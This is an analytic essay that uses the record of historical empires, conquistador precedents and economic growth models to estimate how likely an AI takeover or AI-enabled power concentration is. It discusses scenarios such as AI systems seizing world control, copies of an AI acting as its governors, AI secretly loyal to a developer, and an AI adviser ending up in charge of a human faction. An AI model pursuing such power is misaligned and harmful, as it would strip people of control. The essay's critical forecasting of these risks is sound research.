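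Marchetti and Ausubel explain the 14-day limit by proposing that subjects must renew their submission to a ruler every lunar month, an instinct they trace to competition for fertile women. This is speculation, and the growth curves don't test it. Britain also doesn't fit the limit, since its possessions lay much further away. They say that by their definitions Britain "did not run an empire", which excludes the largest empire in history from the cases that could refute the rule.

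Faster communication has so far raised the largest share of the world's land ruled by one empire, but not the largest share of its people. The Qing governed more than a third of humanity by horse and boat, while the British later had the telegraph and governed about 24%. Even so, some argue that aircraft have made a global empire technically possible.

Distance also forces rulers to trust their governors. A ruler who can't supervise a province has to give its governor troops and taxes, which the governor can use to break away. Taagepera attributes the jump in empire size after 650 BCE to better ways of managing this risk. The Achaemenid king sent inspectors to watch his governors, and China later divided each province's authority among three officials who checked one another. Rulers also moved governors often to keep them from building a local following.

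These methods often failed. The Islamic Caliphate held 11.1 million square kilometres in 750. By 847 the caliphs controlled only 4.6 million, though they still claimed formal authority over 9.5 million, and by 900 they controlled 1 million. The Samanids, who came to rule much of the east, had started as viceroys.

Even loyal governors may have to choose between rival heirs, as the Mongols did after Möngke died. Taagepera and Nemčok's *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns* (2024) puts the average reign at 19 years for hereditary monarchs and 7 for other rulers, and the average dynasty at 200 years. A typical dynasty therefore had to survive about ten successions. Faster messages alone don't make delegation or succession easier, so it matters whether an AI system would need governors or heirs at all.

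Past conquerors could also set records for area by absorbing thinly populated land. Taagepera points out that states have now claimed nearly all such land outside Antarctica, so any further growth has to come at another state's expense. This limits growth in area more than growth in population, since few people lived on that land.

Empires have grown larger over time but have not lasted longer. Taagepera measured duration as the time a polity spent above half its peak area. For 78 large polities that had already ended, the median was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, also from the 2024 book, gives newer figures of 180 years for the top empires and 100 when lesser major states are included. Empires that grew slowly tended to last longer, but the relationship is weak. The British Empire took more than two centuries to assemble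 but spent only 110 years above half its maximum size.

Whether old empires are safer than young ones is unsettled. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found that 168 empires lasted a median of 210 years and a mean of 298. Their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which implies that the risk of collapse is the same at every age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, found instead that the risk rises over a state's first 200 years and then levels off. It used a larger sample of 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Ciliberti's data don't clearly contradict a constant risk, but the test was unlikely to detect a moderate rise because the curve's one parameter came from the same data.

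## What the record is used to show about AI takeover

No state is known to have governed even half of humanity. An AI system that tried to take control of the world, or a group of people using AI to do so, would be attempting something nobody has ever achieved. A forecaster who takes the outside view should therefore start from a low probability of success, and raise it only if AI differs from earlier contenders for world rule in ways that make success more likely.

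Writers on AI risk seldom, if ever, use the population figures to make this argument. The nearest published arguments rely only on the fact that nobody has ruled the world. One is *Stable totalitarianism*, an article about regimes that might last for millennia, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance such a regime would require, and puts the chance of one over roughly the next century below 1%. That estimate combines several guesses, including a 5% chance that a would-be dictator succeeds if the technology allows it, and isn't based on a count of empires.

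*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, makes a related argument. Eight billion general intelligences are already alive today, in the form of people, and none of them can dominate the world. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, grants in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* that no person has ever controlled everything, but argues that an AI could think faster than a person, remember more, run many copies of itself and give them all the same goal. But the contenders in the historical record were states, which already had millions of people working in parallel and archives to store information. Compared with a state, an AI's new advantages are mainly speed and the shared goal.

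### A worked example

The following calculation, which is original to this report, treats each past case as a trial that could have ended in a world empire. None did, but that doesn't prove that success is impossible. Statisticians therefore start with a prior, a spread of probabilities over the possible success rates, and update it on the record.

A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It is U-shaped, so it favours rates near 0 and near 1 over those in the middle, and it works as if the forecaster had already seen half a success and half a failure. After n failures and no successes, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is

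0.5 / (n + 1)

The table compares this with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2). The last column gives the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of n failures in a row.

| Cases counted | Number | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Uniform prior | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polities in Cliopatria | 1,600 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Major empires | 98 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3% |
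| Centuries since 3000 BCE | 50 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Record-setting empires | 5 | 8.3% | 14.3% | 45% |

The estimate depends much more on the reference class, which can change it by a factor of more than 250, than on the prior, which at most doubles it. None of the classes is clearly right. Most of the 1,600 polities never tried to rule the world, so their failure is weak evidence. The count of 98 major empires is only illustrative, and Ciliberti's list of 168 would give an estimate of 0.3%. The five record-setters could be the Achaemenid, Han, Mongol, Qing and British empires, but that means choosing cases by how well they did.

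The rows also measure different chances, the second per empire and the third per century. If ten AI-equipped contenders each counted as one more major empire, the chance that at least one succeeded would be just under 5%, not the 0.5% for a single empire. The formula also treats the empires as independent trials, although many were successive dynasties ruling the same parts of China, or neighbours that blocked each other's expansion. There were therefore fewer independent trials than empires counted.

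The estimate also depends on how success is defined. If ruling a third of humanity were enough, the Qing would count as a success and the estimate for 98 empires would triple to 1.5%.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Empires are only one possible comparison. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is an early attempt to collect others. It concerns a superhuman form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its comparison classes include newly dominant species, governments and corporations, major inventions, and existing AI systems, but not empires. Freitas-Groff's starting estimate of the chance that AGI will control the resources people now control ranged from 5 to 60%, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages of about 16 to 26%.

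These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 0.5% in the table. A figure of 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of all resources, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. Freitas-Groff mixes the two. His species class measures shares of resources and his inventions class measures the chance that an invention transforms society, but he uses the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for both. The estimates also depend on the method of averaging. For the share of resources that a newly dominant species captures, his weighted arithmetic mean is 6% and his weighted geometric mean is 0.014%.

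Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low forecast depends on. His forecasts get more worrying as he puts more weight on what humans did to other animals.

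The reply is fair, but by its own terms someone still has to judge which class fits. In the forum discussion of *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a reader suggested that people facing AI would be more like the other human species that *Homo sapiens* displaced than like mammoths, since those species competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same resources. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and found the base rate too unclear to use, so he gave more weight to the general species class.

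### Small forces and large states

The empire comparison also seems to assume that a contender must start out strong. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that it need not. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years had defeated an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at a meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

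Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with experience in strategy and diplomacy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise start as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge of it.

Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so nearly 99% of his army was local. His coalition may have been as large as the army defending the city. The case is therefore good evidence that a small group can end up ruling a large population, but poor evidence that it can defeat one without allies.

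Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox struck Mexico before the final assault, and the Inca Empire was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso only wanted ports, so none of the three conquered a large empire that disease had left intact. Cortés's capture of the Aztec emperor before the epidemic supports Kokotajlo's view, although Cortés then had to fight his way out of the city.

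Selection is another difficulty. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Counting those as failures and Cortés and Pizarro as successes gives a success rate of 17 to 28% under the same prior as before. Kokotajlo could object that the failed parties never reached an empire to conquer, and excluding them would raise the rate. In either case, the rate is for conquering one empire rather than the world.

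A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk asked why nobody has conquered everything if conquest brings the means for more conquest. The reply was that nobody has had all the money either, although money makes it easier to get more. Larger empires find it harder to communicate across long distances and many languages, and their people have less reason to stick together once their enemies are weak and far away. Another participant proposed that premodern empires had a ceiling of roughly 60 million people, which the Mongols exceeded before promptly splitting. The Qing are a strong counterexample, since they ruled more than six times that ceiling.

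### Population, output and power

A large population did not protect the Qing from a much smaller rival. They still governed about a third of humanity when they lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842 and had to cede Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade. The United Kingdom had about 27 million people, a little over 2% of the world total, though it also brought troops from India.

Fortune's *most powerful economic empires of all time* (2014) notes that for most of history the largest economies were the countries with the most people and land. Industrialisation broke that link, so population share may be a poor measure of how close anyone has since come to dominating the world.

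Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses economic output instead. In it, Tom Davidson asks whether a country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth accelerate, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. In his simplified model, output at time t is

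Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the smaller has doubled its output, the larger has quadrupled, and its share has risen to 75%.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded among themselves, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc must first pass 50% of world output. He thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that mark, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

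The comparison works if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is now about 1 to 3. Multiplying that by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output. The comparison can't apply to the American share itself, because eight times a quarter is 200%.

The eightfold figure also depends on the starting date. In Maddison's estimates, Britain had about 1% of world output in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. Starting in 1500 gives a rise of about eightfold, but much of it came before the steam engine. Starting in 1700 gives a rise of about threefold, which would take the United States only to about 50%, roughly Davidson's threshold. AI might have a larger effect than steam did, but the British precedent would not support a forecast based on that assumption.

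Davidson regards the spread of technology as the most serious obstacle. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling profitable products abroad and keep out spies and hackers. It would also give up large gains from trade, because AI systems would be most useful when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. Britain's lead eroded in much this way as Germany and the United States industrialised.

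He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, is most likely to try, by extending existing export controls on AI chips. A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

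A single company would face a harder task. Davidson considers a company that has acquired $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion in productive physical capital. It would need nine doublings to overtake everyone else, so doing that within nine months would mean doubling every month. He originally expected physical capital to take about a year to double after AGI, though he now finds faster growth more plausible.

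Whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage is disputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility "deeply uncertain", but warns that foreign governments may fear it anyway. It also uses a stricter standard than Bostrom, requiring that the leader be able to hold its position indefinitely, which no empire has managed.

### Limits that AI could remove

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list several limits on the power of past rulers. Rulers relied on generals and officials who could remove them, and on ordinary people who could withhold their labour or refuse to fight. Rival countries challenged weak governments, and leaders eventually died. AI could make rulers less dependent on other people by replacing officials, workers and soldiers, and could make death less of a limit by carrying out a ruler's aims afterwards.

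Governors and heirs broke up many earlier empires. An AI system could use copies of itself as governors and would not need an heir. A human ruler who relied on AI, however, would have to trust whoever built it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* discusses systems that might be secretly loyal to a developer or another small group, and suggests that fear of an AI turning on its user could deter some people from attempting a power grab. Copies also share their faults, so a ruler could lose every province to a disloyal AI system, rather than the one province a disloyal human governor might take.

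Rival states are harder to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if its systems improved themselves quickly enough. Other countries might prevent this by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, and so gain access to the AI. If the project were a private company, its own government could also take control of it. Those checks would be weaker against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

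If rivals have similar AI, a general rise in capability does not favour any one of them. *The bullseye framework* describes a future where every rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful safe ones, so making all of them stronger changes nothing. The likelihood of a takeover then depends mainly on the gap between the leader and everyone else, and the historical record can't show how large that gap will be.

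### What counts as ruling the world

Population shares measure how many people lived under a ruler, not how closely the ruler controlled them. One participant in *What do you imagine, when you imagine "taking over the world"?*, an online discussion, distinguishes authority with ordinary human limits from control over everything people do. Napoleon, who had the first kind, could make his brother a king but might not have been able to stop him from making a bad decision.

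The Qing also had much less control than their share of world population suggests. *The Collapse of China's Fiscal State* describes a government that could decree policy at will but could no longer assess land or find new revenue. It also claims that the state could not count its subjects, which seems too strong because there were household registers, though some were unreliable. A world ruler with AI surveillance might therefore control people far more closely than any government in the record, even while ruling a smaller share of the world's population.

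Past empires are a closer comparison for AI-enabled power concentration than for AI takeover. In power concentration, a person, company or government uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. The people in charge would still be human and might start with an existing state. In a takeover, AI systems rather than a state gain control of the world against human wishes.

Even then, 80,000 Hours points out, a successful coup might be only a first step toward ruling the world, because no single government makes all the important decisions today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting that outcome also has to explain why the usual means of correcting abuses would fail. Stead and Hobbs include that failure in their definition of extreme power concentration, which requires that a small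 group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

Population share could become a misleading measure. Forethought warns that advanced AI may allow very rapid population growth, through digital people or artificial wombs. A state could then govern most of the world's population without conquering anyone. If a world government gave each person one vote, the fastest-growing country could take it over, so Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance.
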